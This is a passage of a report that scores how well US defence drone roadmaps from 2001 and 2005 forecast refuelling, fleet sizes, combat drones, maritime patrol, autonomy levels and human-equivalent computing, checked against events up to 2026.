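# How Well Government Technology Roadmaps of 2000 to 2015 Forecast Autonomous Systems and AI

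## What the documents were and how their forecasts are scored

A technology roadmap is an official document that sets out which capabilities an organisation expects or wants, and by when. Between about 2000 and 2015, defence ministries, transport agencies and foresight offices (government units that study the long-term future) published many roadmaps and vision documents about machines that work without a person at the controls. They gave dates for pilotless combat aircraft, self-driving cars, household robots and artificial intelligence (AI). Most of those dates have passed, so anyone can check the forecasts against events.

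The stated purposes of the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) were to help Pentagon decision makers plan the development and purchase of unmanned aircraft, and to guide industry in developing the technology. It covered 25 years because a generation of aircraft technology typically takes that long to go from laboratory to service. The armed services and a joint council kept the power to authorise aircraft and rank requirements, so the roadmap could influence programmes only through budgets that other people wrote. It also argued for unmanned aircraft, explaining early on why they suit "dull, dirty, or dangerous" missions and citing the B-2 bomber crews who flew 30-hour round trips from Missouri to Serbia in 1999.

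Foresight offices more often wrote to warn ministers of changes that might require a policy. These motives matter for scoring because an office that wants money for a technology has some reason to predict that it will arrive early, while an office that warns may describe a future it hopes will not happen.

*Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (Grabowski and Rajkowski, 2013) reviewed more than 100 official documents for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. Fewer than half discussed unmanned systems and autonomy, and only 14 discussed autonomy at any length. The oldest of the 14 dates from 2007. Earlier roadmaps therefore made forecasts about autonomy before the word had a settled meaning.

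Eight groups of documents make up the record:

- The Pentagon's drone roadmaps of 2001 and 2005 dated new fleets and missions for unmanned aircraft.
- The same roadmaps included a ten-step scale of autonomy and a forecast of computers equal to the human brain.
- A US law set the goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015.
- US joint and Air Force plans from 2007 to 2013 moved the emphasis from the vehicles to their autonomy.
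- US and European plans aimed to open ordinary airspace to civil drones.
- Government transport plans dated the arrival of self-driving cars.
- Japanese and South Korean plans put robots into people's homes.
- General foresight reports covered the whole of society, and sometimes AI within it.

### Forecasts, goals, plans and scenarios

A forecast is a statement that something will exist or happen by a date. A goal is a statement that something should exist or happen by a date, whether or not its author expects it to. A plan is a goal backed by money, a schedule and an organisation that has to deliver it. A scenario describes one possible future, usually beside others, and its author need not think it likely.

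The 2005 roadmap contains examples of the first three. One table gives five-year windows for 15 capabilities. These are forecasts, because the roadmap explains that the years mark when each capability is expected to become available for fielding. The roadmap also lists nine goals, such as secure data links for all the larger drones. Unlike the forecasts, which assign no one responsibility for achieving them, the goals name the services that must cooperate, but they give no years. The inventory of drones then in service also includes a plan for 51 Global Hawk reconnaissance aircraft.

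A missed forecast means that its authors misjudged the world, whereas a missed goal may mean only that nobody paid for it, or that the people who set it never thought it likely and wanted to push a reluctant bureaucracy. The distinction is less clear when an office forecasts a technology it also funds, because the date is then partly a statement of intent. Scenarios are scored only if their authors commit to one of them.

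### Automation, remote piloting and autonomy

An automated machine carries out a fixed sequence, such as a washing machine's cycle of filling, turning and draining. A remotely piloted machine, such as a camera drone, has nobody on board, but a person steers it over a data link. An autonomous machine chooses its own actions towards a set task without step-by-step human control. For example, a driverless taxi receives an address and works out when to change lanes and how to get past a badly parked van.

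Official writers were slow to separate the three. According to Grabowski and Rajkowski, the Pentagon made its first concerted attempt in the 2011 edition of its roadmap, where automatic systems are "fully preprogrammed" and autonomous ones are "self-directed toward a goal". A year later the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that the effort to define autonomy had wasted time and money. Before 2011, usage was loose. The 2005 roadmap described Global Hawk as already able to operate "completely autonomously" from take-off to landing, although a flight along a pre-set route fits the later definition of automation better. Forecasts about autonomy therefore have to be judged by what the machine did, regardless of what its owner called it.

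### From a dated sentence to a verdict

This report scores only forecasts that give a date, so it excludes the 2005 roadmap's prediction that onboard computing power will "eventually" outstrip data links. It also keeps any qualifiers beside the verdict. For example, the roadmap's forecast for 2015 is that hypersonic cruise missiles "could be in use" with operational commands. Because "could" is a weaker claim than "will", the verdict includes the word.

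Researchers have handled such hedges in different ways. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked 1990s forecasts about warfare in 2020. They replaced phrases such as "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made" with a flat assertion that the technology would exist. This makes 81 forecasts from five very different authors easy to compare, but it holds cautious authors to claims they did not make. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a consultancy's study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead excluded eight of 769 forecasts because they were causal or used vague words like "perhaps".

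Each statement is then checked against three thresholds. *Demonstrated* means that a working system did the task in a real test. *Fielded* means that its intended users use it routinely. *Adopted at the forecast scale* means that they use it in the numbers, or the share, that the document named. Mullins illustrates the difference between the first and last thresholds with flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then failed. The main verdict uses the threshold that matches the statement's wording, and the other two record how far the technology got.

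Each forecast receives one of four verdicts. It is *met* if the event happened by the forecast date, *late* if the event happened after that date but before the day of scoring, and *not met* if the event had still not happened by the day of scoring. It *cannot be scored* if the wording is too vague, if there is too little public evidence, or if the forecast date has not passed and the event has not happened. The forecast date is 31 December of the year given, or of the final year if the forecast gives a range.

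Every statement receives two verdicts, one at the end of the tenth year after publication and one in December 2026. The first allows all the documents to be compared at the same age. The second includes technologies that arrived after a long delay, but it favours older documents, because a forecast from 2001 has had 25 years to come true and one from 2013 has had only 13. The report also records slips and omissions. A *slip* is the number of years by which an event, or the date given for it in later editions, fell after the first forecast date. An *omission* is an important development that a document left out but should have covered, given its scope.

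The US National Academies hold that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. A roadmap with wrong dates, for example, may still have led a ministry to fund the right laboratory. Outsiders can find little evidence of that kind of success, but they can check whether a predicted development happened by its forecast date.

### Two rules from earlier research

On the nine-level technology readiness scale, a finished system has passed its tests at level 8 and has worked in real operations at level 9. Kott and Perconti called a forecast entirely true if, by 2020 and in any technologically developed country, a system had reached level 8, was on sale, or was in operational use, even experimentally. They chose not to require level 9 because they wanted to judge the technology alone, and they reasoned that whether an army uses a weapon depends on wars and politics. Ten senior US Army scientists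 rated the forecasts and could give partial credit between 0 and 1, though most of their scores were 0 or 1.

This rule is lenient when applied to a government roadmap, because foreign systems count and so do systems that nobody has bought. A forecast about what one country's forces would have can therefore be scored as a hit even if those forces don't have the system.

The other rule sets how far off the date may be. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) counts a forecast as successful if the event happens within 30 percent of the horizon either side of the forecast year. The horizon is the number of years between a forecast's publication and the date it names. Mullins, who used the same rule, gives the example of a forecast made in 1990 for 2000, which succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. The allowance is 18 months either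 way for a five-year forecast and six years for a twenty-year one.

This rule counts an event that comes too early as a failure, whereas the four verdicts above count it as met. The rule is reasonable if the forecast is meant to time an investment, since a ministry that prepares for 2020 will not be ready if the technology arrives in 2010. Mullins made an exception for forecasts that give a range of years, which are judged by whether the event falls within the range.

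Neither rule settles which event a forecast was about. Fye et al. found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others. Mullins found a 1964 forecast that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984. As Mullins noted, the bazooka had been in service since 1942, so the forecasters presumably meant something else.

### A worked example: refuelling in flight

The forecast table in the 2005 roadmap for unmanned aircraft lists "Field fully automated aerial refueling capability" under endurance, with the window 2010-15. The natural reading is that drones would be able to refuel in flight with nobody steering them, which would let them stay up longer.

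Air forces refuel aircraft in flight in two ways. In the probe-and-drogue method, the tanker trails a hose with a basket on its end, and the receiving pilot flies a probe into the basket, so the receiving pilot needs most of the skill. In the boom method, an operator on the tanker steers a rigid pipe into a socket on the receiving aircraft while that aircraft holds its position.

On 22 April 2015 the X-47B, a fighter-sized tailless drone that Northrop Grumman built for the US Navy, took on more than 4,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker over the Chesapeake Bay. It was the first unmanned aircraft to refuel in flight, according to Naval Air Systems Command's *Fueled in flight*. The Navy called the refueling autonomous, but Electronic Design's *Autonomous Aerial Refueling Highlights Command-Control of Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) reports that the X-47B followed pre-programmed instructions with no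 pilot on the ground. That is closer to automation than to autonomy, and it matches the wording of the forecast.

This was the last test of a demonstration programme, and the aviation news service AIN (2015) reported that the aircraft would now retire. In Army Recognition's *NGC, US Navy X-47B Unmanned Aircraft Demonstrates the First Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2015), Northrop's programme manager said that refuelling of this kind was "now feasible" but that more flight tests would certainly help. The system had therefore not reached readiness level 8.

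Automated refuelling entered service later, by the other method and for other aircraft. Airbus automated the boom on its A330 tanker, using computer vision to find the receiving aircraft and guide the boom into its socket. Airbus (2022) dated the start of the work to 2018 and announced certification for daylight use in July 2022, with F-16 fighters and other A330 tankers as the receivers (Airbus, 2023). Singapore's air force used the system operationally by day that same year, according to Aviation Week. AIN (2026) reported that Spain's aerospace institute gave it full certification in early February 2026, covering day and night refuelling of Singapore's F-16s and F-15s. Pilots fly all of these receivers and hold them in place behind the tanker, which keeps its refuelling operator, though with less to do.

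The roadmap was written for US forces, but the United States is further behind. Boeing (2025) described an Air Force research contract to automate the boom and help uncrewed aircraft navigate to the tanker. Boeing (2026) reported in June that a new 3D display for the human boom operators on the KC-46, the newest US tanker, had finished its first phase of flight tests.

If the range 2010-15 ends at the start of 2015, its midpoint is 2012.5, which gives a horizon of 7.5 years from 2005. The rule allows an error of 30 percent of the horizon, or 2.25 years, so the window runs from roughly April 2010 to September 2014. The X-47B's April 2015 flight missed it by less than seven months. If the range runs to the end of 2015, the midpoint is 2013, the horizon is eight years and the allowance is 2.4 years. The window then closes in late May 2015, and the flight falls inside it. The forecast also succeeds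 under the exception that Mullins made for ranges, again provided that all of 2015 counts.

| Test | Event that counts | End of 2015 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated, with a drone as receiver | X-47B, April 2015 | Met | Met |
| The same flight under the 30 percent rule, midpoint 2012.5 | X-47B, April 2015 | Late | Late |
| Readiness level 8 anywhere, piloted receivers allowed | A330 certification, July 2022 | Not met | Late |
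| Fielded, piloted receivers allowed | Singapore's tankers, 2022 | Not met | Late |
| Fielded, with a drone as receiver | None found | Not met | Not met |
| Adopted at the forecast scale | The entry names no scale | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |

The main verdict, on the fifth line, is that the forecast was not met by either date. The entry begins with the word "Field", and the Office of the Secretary of Defense defined its years as the time when a capability would be available for fielding. A single flight by a demonstrator about to be retired does not meet either standard. Singapore has fielded its tankers, but they refuel piloted fighters, and the forecast appeared in a document about unmanned aircraft.

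This judgement reflects the roadmap's purpose, which was to help people plan purchases. A planner who counted on having drones that could refuel in flight by 2015 would still have been waiting for them in 2026. The judgement may be harsh on the engineering, since "available for fielding" is a claim about technology and didn't oblige anyone to buy it. The Navy showed within the published range that the technique worked, although the flight tests were still missing.

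## The Pentagon's drone roadmaps of 2001 and 2005: fleets and missions

The refuelling forecast appeared in the third edition of the Pentagon's drone roadmap. Its method dated back to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001). That edition's planners started with commanders' needs, looked for technologies that could meet them, and extended past trends in each technology to estimate the year it would be ready to field.

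The roadmaps identified needs from lists that the heads of the nine US joint commands send to the Pentagon every year, ranking the gaps in what their forces can do. The 1999 lists contained 146 requests. Planners marked 57 of them, or 39 percent, as jobs that drones might do, and a single flight demonstration or technical study was enough for a request to qualify. In 2005 the Office of the Secretary of Defense repeated the exercise and judged that drones could help with 27 of 50 gaps, although the commanders had specifically requested unmanned aircraft for only four. Much of the demand for drones therefore came from how planners interpreted more general requests.

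The planners called their trend lines "Moore's Laws", after Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every 12 to 18 months. They used the trend line for processor speed to set 2016 as the date for mapping mines in the surf in real time. A Navy research system that searched a drone's video for sea mines near the beach would need an hour on a 500-megahertz processor, even with improved software. An answer within one second would take a processor 3,600 times as fast, running at 1,800 gigahertz, a speed the trend line reached in 2016. The planners did warn that silicon chips would be reaching their limits by then.

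The planners described the roadmap as a map of opportunities, "a descriptive, not a prescriptive, future" for drones, and said its conclusions had no funding. They estimated that a capability shown in a laboratory usually takes 15 years to reach the field. Their own milestones fit that estimate badly, because ten of the 19 were dated 2005 or earlier and would have needed laboratory demonstrations by about 1990. The planners partly addressed this problem by noting that some of the capabilities already existed in laboratories and that commercial firms would soon supply others.

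### The size of the fleet

At the end of 2000 the US armed forces had 90 drones in the field. Most were Hunters and Pioneers, two reconnaissance types that the services already planned to retire. Budgets provided for 290 by 2010, a total of planned purchases rather than an extrapolation from past trends. The 2005 roadmap counted 250 drones and raised the forecast to 675 by 2010 and 1,400 by 2015.

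The fleet reached the forecast 290 aircraft, almost certainly years early. By 2005 the Army had money for 63 sets of four Shadow reconnaissance drones. Those 252 Shadows and the 60 Predators already in the field (long-endurance aircraft that the Air Force had begun to arm) total 312. The forecast might well fail under Fye and colleagues' rule, which treats an event that comes too early as a miss. A planner who relied on the forecast would have bought too few aircraft. In Afghanistan and Iraq, commanders asked the same small force of Predators to find targets, mark them for piloted aircraft and attack them.

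War explains most of the error. In 2001 the planners expected the Pentagon to invest about $4.2 billion in drones over the decade, a figure they reached by extending the budgeted rate to 2010. The annual figures in the 2005 edition add up to about the same sum for fiscal years 2001 to 2004 alone. The planners had stopped updating their figures in December 2000, nine months before the attacks of 11 September, and could not have predicted from trends in engines or sensors that the budget would soon multiply.

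The 2001 roadmap also underestimated small drones. Its count of 90 left out 82 Exdrones, 80-pound aircraft built to jam radios, and about 50 hand-launched Pointers, both of which it listed as leftovers from old programmes. The Marines had a prototype of the four-pound Dragon Eye and planned to evaluate 30 of them in 2002. In 2005 they planned to buy 467 sets of three, or 1,401 aircraft. The Army, the Air Force and the special operations forces were buying 847 Ravens, a smaller successor to the Pointer.

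The services planned to buy 2,248 of these two hand-launched types, more than three times the 675 larger drones forecast for 2010. If they bought at least half of that number, most of the drones they owned in 2010 were small types that both fleet forecasts excluded. Only the 2005 planners stated the exclusion. Testing their figures of 675 and 1,400 would require an official count that leaves out the same small aircraft, so this report does not judge either figure.

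The omission affected the forecasts of spending less than the forecasts of fleet size, because a Raven costs far less than a Global Hawk. It also made it much harder to see who would use drones. The roadmaps gave most of their detail to aircraft controlled by a headquarters, while the largest purchases by number were for platoons that wanted to see over the next hill.

### Capabilities read off trend lines

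The 2005 table of 15 capabilities repeats ten from 2001. For nine of them, it replaces the single year with a five-year window that contains it. For example, the date for surf-zone mines went from 2016 to 2015-20. The tenth, a drone inaudible from 500 to 1,000 feet, moved from 2004 to 2005-10. The table doesn't show whether the dates stayed stable because the trends had held or because the planners had copied the old lines.

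Most of the table is worded too vaguely to score. For example, one entry for 2005-10 is automatic target recognition "for large numbers of military vehicles", which could mean many types of vehicle or many vehicles at once. The entry includes no error rate and doesn't specify conditions, so it would cover both a program that recognises tanks in the desert on a clear day and one that recognises them in a town under camouflage nets.

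Another entry for 2005-10 is to field a sensor that detects targets under trees. Research agencies already had a demonstration programme for foliage-penetrating radar in 2001. "Field" clearly means putting the sensor into service, but the planners did not specify the type of target, the density of forest or the share of targets it should find. Armed forces also seldom publish such figures for radars in service, so the forecast is hard to check. The forecast that a drone would recognise a face from four nautical miles has the same problem.

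The mine-mapping entry is more exact, but only about the computer. No processor has come near a clock speed of 1,800 gigahertz, although many slower ones working in parallel can do the same amount of work per second. The calculation ignored the quality of the video and the number of false alarms, so processing speed alone can't establish whether a drone can map mines in breaking waves. The 2005 planners nonetheless used the entry as their model example. They noted that the processing speed should be available just as the Navy introduced its combat drone, so the Navy could reasonably ask for the capability in that aircraft, but the aircraft never entered service.

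Two other forecasts were easy to check. Automated refuelling did not enter routine service as predicted. The forecast of a tactical drone with a heavy-fuel engine by 2010 was safe, since the Army already had 18 Hunters with such an engine on order.

### The mission chart

A second chart in the 2005 edition forecast when drones would be introduced into 11 kinds of mission then flown by piloted aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005) reported its dates. Drones would begin to attack air defences in 2005-10. Signals intelligence (the interception of radio and radar emissions), maritime patrol and strikes deep inside defended territory would follow in 2010-15. Drones would work as tankers from 2015-20, fight other aircraft from 2020-25 and carry cargo and passengers from 2025-30. The chart's heading refers to introduction into operations, so a forecast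 counts as met when drones are fielded for that mission.

The planners' survey of commanders gives a reason to doubt the later dates. In 2004 the commands and services ranked 18 missions for four classes of drone. They ranked reconnaissance first in every class, even for combat drones, where strike came third. The 18 missions did not include tanker work or air combat, and the closest to airlift was resupplying special forces teams. An appendix to the same edition also left air combat and airlift on the "to do" list until drones had better autonomy, although the chart gave dates for both.

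Signals intelligence is the only mission that was clearly met, but it was hardly a forecast. The 2005 edition's table of experience records that Global Hawk had carried signals equipment in Iraq since 2004, six years before the forecast window opened. Elsewhere, the text describes signals collection both as something drones were already doing and as something they would do later.

### How the combat drone ended

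Deep strikes and attacks on air defences both depended on one programme, Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS), which began as two projects. In 1999 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, hired Boeing to build the X-45 with the Air Force, and a parallel project with the Navy led to Northrop Grumman's X-47. The first X-45 flew in May 2002 and the first X-47 in February 2003. The Pentagon merged the projects under DARPA in fiscal 2004, and that year the programme demonstrated weapon delivery and coordinated flight.

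In 2001 the planners correctly forecast that neither project was likely to lead to a fielded combat drone before 2010. In 2005 they switched to an earlier date, with a chart that showed J-UCAS taking over attacks on air defences by 2010. That date was out of reach even before the programme was cut. The larger demonstrators, the X-45C and X-47B, were not due to fly until 2007, and by early 2006 the plan was to decide around 2012 whether to develop an operational aircraft. Under the planners' old rule of 15 years from first flight to fielding, an aircraft first flown in 2002 would reach the field in about 2017.

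Meanwhile the aircraft had grown, from about 12,000 pounds for the X-45A to 36,500 for the X-45C. Michael Francis, who ran J-UCAS, explained the change in *Unmanned Combat Aircraft Program Takes Off*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association. The original idea was an aircraft cheap enough for a commander to lose, which Francis compared to a styrofoam cup, flying from bases near the fighting. After September 2001 the Pentagon could no longer count on having such bases, so it wanted more range, which required more fuel and a bigger airframe. Lewis reported in the aviation news service FlightGlobal that the Pentagon planned to drop an intermediate design, the X-45B, for a version with twice the range.

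A cost comparison in the 2001 edition shows why the extra weight mattered. The planners priced an F-16 fighter at $30 million. Removing the pilot's seat, displays and oxygen would save about $5 million, but a converted F-16 would need a ground station priced at $25 million, so the buyer would break even only at the fifth aircraft. A small, purpose-built combat drone at $10 million, with a $20 million station, would break even at the first aircraft and save $60 million on a group of four.

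Drones saved money only if they were small, because by the planners' rule of thumb an aircraft's price rises with its empty weight. In September 2005 the Air Force general Donald Hoffman, a senior procurement officer, told a seminar that if an aircraft is "big enough to hold a man", the service's analysis favoured putting a pilot in it. He called the cost "a wash", since the money saved on the cockpit went into secure data links.

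The Pentagon cancelled J-UCAS within months of releasing the roadmap in August 2005. Control passed from DARPA to a joint Air Force and Navy office on 1 November, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* dates the cancellation to early January 2006. *Who Killed the Killer Drone Redux* (2006) reported that in February the Pentagon told the Navy to take over the work and moved the Air Force's share of the money to a new, loosely defined long-range strike programme. J-UCAS had been the second-largest item in the drone budget, with $4.7 billion planned for 2005 to 2011 out of $15.4 billion for all drone development and purchases.

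The Pentagon still supported unmanned strike aircraft in principle. Weatherington (2006), an official who worked on the roadmaps, reported in the briefing *Unmanned Combat Air Systems* guidance from the same defence review that about 45 percent of the future long-range strike force would be unmanned. Axe (2006), in *Who Killed the Killer Drone*, thought that the Air Force would either start again or build on an existing secret aircraft.

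Service and budget choices ended J-UCAS while its prototypes were performing well, but technical problems also contributed to the missed date. The 2005 edition listed those that remained, including finding and attacking mobile air defences automatically and securing data links against jamming. Nobody had solved these for a fielded aircraft, so the combat drone would probably have been late even with continued funding. No US drone is publicly known to have taken over either mission by December 2026, although a secret aircraft could have done so.

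An armed drone arrived early, even though strike was not among the 15 mission areas into which the 2001 planners sorted commanders' requests for drones. That year the Air Force fired Hellfire missiles from a Predator, a reconnaissance aircraft already in production, and by the end of the year Predators were attacking targets in Afghanistan. They worked where air defences were weak. The planners had hoped to use J-UCAS against strong defences.

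### From the X-47B to the carrier tanker

The Navy continued its half of the programme and chose the X-47B over the X-45C in August 2007, but it had already described the demonstration aircraft in a briefing as not intended for operational use. The X-47B refuelled in flight in April 2015, as the Navy was retiring it, and no operational strike version followed.

The carrier drone that did follow is Boeing's MQ-25, a tanker that will refuel aircraft near a carrier so that F/A-18 fighters no longer have to. The 2005 chart had expected unmanned tankers by 2020, but as successors to large land-based tankers such as the KC-135. The failed refuelling forecast concerned drones that receive fuel, whereas the MQ-25 supplies it.

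Defense One's *Navy's drone refueler notches first flight* (2026) traces the delays. The Navy first planned to have an initial operational unit by 2024, four years after the chart's window closed. The date then moved to 2026, to 2027 and, in the April 2026 budget papers, to February 2029. A prototype had flown in 2019 and later passed fuel to three types of Navy aircraft, so the basic technique worked. Pentagon reports attributed the delays to the pandemic's effect on suppliers, design problems and poor quality. These are engineering and production failures, although the Navy also lost years by starting with a demonstrator it never meant to field.

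The first production MQ-25A flew for two hours on 25 April 2026. On 19 May the acting Navy secretary announced approval for low-rate production, according to the U.S. Navy's *MQ-25A Stingray*. The Navy plans to have 76 of the drones. The Maritime Executive's *One Step Forward, One Step Back for U.S. Navy's Next Carrier-Based Drone* (2026) dates the first planning for carrier drones to 2000, so if the present schedule holds, the first operational unit will come almost three decades after planning began.

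### Maritime patrol, air combat and airlift

Maritime patrol is the clearest case of a forecast that came true late. The aircraft called Broad Area Maritime Surveillance in the 2005 edition became Northrop Grumman's MQ-4C Triton, a naval relative of Global Hawk. The Navy wanted several at each base so that one could always be in the air, up to 2,000 nautical miles away. Northrop Grumman's *MQ-4C Triton* dates an early operating capability with the Pacific Fleet to May 2020. *US Navy declares initial operational capability for MQ-4C Triton* (Rosenberg, 2023) reports that the Navy declared initial operational capability in August 2023, with five aircraft delivered. The forecast had allowed until the end of 2015, so the aircraft was five years late by the first date and eight by the second.

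Funding was part of the reason. The budget table in the 2005 edition listed no money for the programme in fiscal 2006 and put four fifths of its $1.2 billion in 2009 to 2011. Engineering problems were another part. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the Navy had declared the Triton operational before its initial operational testing, with known deficiencies uncorrected, because the Navy thought the aircraft would be useful to the fleet anyway.

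The Navy uses the MQ-4C Triton routinely. Seapower's *Navy's MQ-4C Triton Maritime UAV Picks up the Tempo* reported that the aircraft was working in three regions by October 2024, and that the Navy then flew 45 missions a month for six months. The Triton flies alongside a piloted patrol aircraft, as the 2005 planners intended.

Air combat was due by the end of 2025, but no US drone had taken on that mission by then. John Jumper, who led the Air Force until 2005, said that year that he would hesitate to give drones the mission until they could match well-trained pilots, though he saw no obstacle in principle. The state of the technology supported this caution. The Air Force now plans to use collaborative combat aircraft, drones that accompany piloted fighters, which is a more modest goal than the replacement of F-15s and F-16s on the 2005 chart.

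The forecast period for unmanned airlift runs to the end of 2030. The planners thought the flying itself was largely solved, because NASA had flown an unmanned Boeing 720 in the 1980s. They expected the difficulty to be that passengers might refuse to board an aircraft without a crew and that countries might not let one land.

The tenth year after publication ends in 2011 for the first two rows below and in 2015 for the others.

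| Statement | Forecast date | Event that counts | Tenth year | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet grows from 90 to 290 | 2010 | Funded Shadows and fielded Predators exceed 290 | Met | Met |
| No fielded combat drone from the X-45 or Navy projects before 2010 | 2010 | Programme cancelled, 2006 | Met | Met |
| 675 larger drones, then 1,400 | 2010, 2015 | No matching count | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
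| Recognise large numbers of military vehicles | 2005-10 | Wording too vague | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Field a sensor for targets under trees | 2005-10 | No performance level given | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Map surf-zone mines in real time | 2015-20 | Date covers computing only | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Drones attack air defences | 2005-10 | None found | Not met | Not met |
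| Drones collect signals intelligence | 2010-15 | Global Hawk in Iraq, 2004 | Met | Met |
| Drones patrol the sea | 2010-15 | MQ-4C, 2020 or 2023 | Not met | Late |
| Drones strike defended territory | 2010-15 | None found | Not met | Not met |
| Drones serve as tankers | 2015-20 | MQ-25, due 2029 | Cannot be scored | Not met |
| Drones fight other aircraft | 2020-25 | None found | Cannot be scored | Not met |
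| Drones take over airlift | 2025-30 | Window still open | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |

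## The Pentagon's autonomy scale and its forecast of human-equivalent computers

The 2005 planners put off air combat and airlift until drones had better autonomy. They had a scale for measuring it, the ten autonomous control levels defined by the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002), the second edition of the drone roadmap, a Pentagon programme on fixed-wing aircraft had needed a way to measure autonomy in 2000. The 2002 and 2005 editions print the same ten labels on a chart with little explanation, so the explanations below are the plainest readings of the labels.

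1. *Remotely guided.* A person steers the aircraft over a data link.
2. *Real-time health and diagnosis.* The aircraft monitors its own condition and reports faults in flight.
3. *Adapt to failures and flight conditions.* It compensates for a fault or for rough weather and keeps flying.
4. *Onboard route replanning.* It works out a new route when the old one no longer suits.
5. *Group coordination.* Several aircraft share information and fit their movements together.
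6. *Group tactical replanning.* The group changes its plan during the mission, for example by reassigning targets.
7. *Group tactical goals.* People give the group an objective, such as disabling a radar site, and it decides how to go about it.
8. *Distributed control.* The aircraft share the decisions among themselves and have no single leader.
9. *Group strategic goals.* The group pursues a broader aim and chooses its own tasks in support of it.
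10. *Fully autonomous swarms.* A group of unmanned aircraft runs itself.

Aircraft in service ranked near the bottom of the scale. The 2005 planners cited Predator as an example of a drone with a pilot in the loop and Global Hawk as an example of an autonomous one. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had placed Global Hawk between levels 2 and 3 in 2001. The 2005 planners put it at almost level 3 because it could diagnose its own faults and adapt to some of them. They traced the autonomous approach back to Condor, a high-altitude drone that DARPA built in 1988. Condor flew its whole route from a program, and its ground station had no stick or rudder pedals, but its autonomy was limited to switching to backup systems and choosing alternate runways. Progress from Condor to just short of level 3 therefore took about 17 years.

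The services planned to move up the scale much faster after that. In 2001 the Air Force intended to demonstrate level 6 by 2007 and level 8 by 2013, and the Navy aimed for level 7 by 2008. At the Air Force's pace of three years per level, it would have reached level 9 in 2016 and level 10 in 2019, within the chart's time axis, which runs to 2025. Later editions gave their own dates for swarms.

The 2005 edition marked J-UCAS as a goal on the chart, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote that it would demonstrate "at least level 6". Before the Pentagon cancelled the programme, the plan was for the aircraft to share target information and parts of the mission plan, and together update their routes, divide up the weapons and combine their data into one picture of the battle.

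### Why nobody can score the levels

These goals can't be scored as met or missed, because no edition defines a test for reaching a level. Level 6 might include both a pair of drones that swaps targets once, on a clear day and against a known radar, and a squadron that swaps targets in bad weather while the enemy jams its radios.

The scale also mixes individual autonomy with group coordination. Levels 1 to 4 describe how well one aircraft operates on its own, and every level from 5 upwards requires a group. A single aircraft therefore can't rise above level 4, however advanced its software, while a group of simple ones might qualify for the top level. Small drones were already cooperating on complex missions "with no human in the loop" when the 2005 edition came out. *Flight Demonstrations of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarming Concepts* (Bamberger, Watson and colleagues, 2006) describes these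 experiments, which Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory ran from 2001 to 2005. In one approach, drones are drawn towards or pushed away from points on a shared map, much as ants follow scent trails.

That matches the label for level 10, and it came before Global Hawk had fully reached level 3. The experimenters' drones were small, and the planners surely had something more formidable in mind for 2025. In the same edition, they described swarm control as only just leaving basic research and thought teaming would take small drones from level 2 to level 6. The labels don't distinguish between the two kinds of swarm, though.

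### The arithmetic of a human-equivalent computer

The planners expected computing power to raise drones' level on the autonomy scale. In 2001 they called onboard processing the key to autonomous operations, and in 2005 they asked what it would take to replace a pilot with a machine that thought at least as fast as the pilot.

The Pentagon began its forecast with a "generally agreed" estimate that a person's abilities equate to 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) in speed and 100 million megabytes in memory. That is a speed of 10^14 instructions per second and a memory of 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes. One chart plotted a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human by these two measures, alongside a 1995 personal computer and IBM's chess machine Deep Blue.

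The planners then dated the moment when machines would catch up:

- Supercomputers were within a factor of ten of the human figures and "could achieve human parity by the 2015 timeframe".
- Microprocessors would match the brain's speed around 2015.
- A human-equivalent computer the size of a PC would be ready for use in aircraft in 2025-30.
- A 100-million-MIPS processor would cost close to $10,000 by 2030.
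- The memory of a PC would equal a person's closer to 2030, by other people's estimates.

The first two dates are hard to reconcile. If speed doubles every 18 months, as the planners assumed elsewhere, a supercomputer that is ten times too slow needs about 3.3 doublings, or five years, to catch up. That gives 2010, so the 2015 date for supercomputers was cautious. A good desktop processor of the time managed roughly 10,000 MIPS, which is 10,000 times too slow. Closing that gap takes a little over 13 doublings, or 20 years, which gives 2025. By the planners' own rule, the 2015 date for microprocessors was ten years too early, but the window for a PC-sized machine fits the rule well.

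An earlier slip had the same cause. The 2001 edition forecast processors running at 1 gigahertz within the year and at 1,000 gigahertz by 2013. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or 15 years at the stated rate, so the date should have been 2016. The 2002 edition moved the date to 2015-20.

The estimate of the brain's speed is much less certain than "generally agreed" suggests, and the planners did not show how it was derived. Even a large error, though, would change the dates fairly little. If the brain is ten times faster than they assumed, parity comes five years later, and if it is a thousand times faster, 15 years later.

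### Instructions and floating-point operations

Checking the forecast takes some care with units, because supercomputer builders report speed in floating-point operations per second, not MIPS. A floating-point operation is a calculation on numbers with a decimal point. An instruction is any single step a processor carries out, such as adding two whole numbers, fetching a value from memory or jumping to another part of the program, and how much work it does depends on the chip's design. One instruction may perform no floating-point operations, or dozens if it applies the same calculation to many numbers at once.

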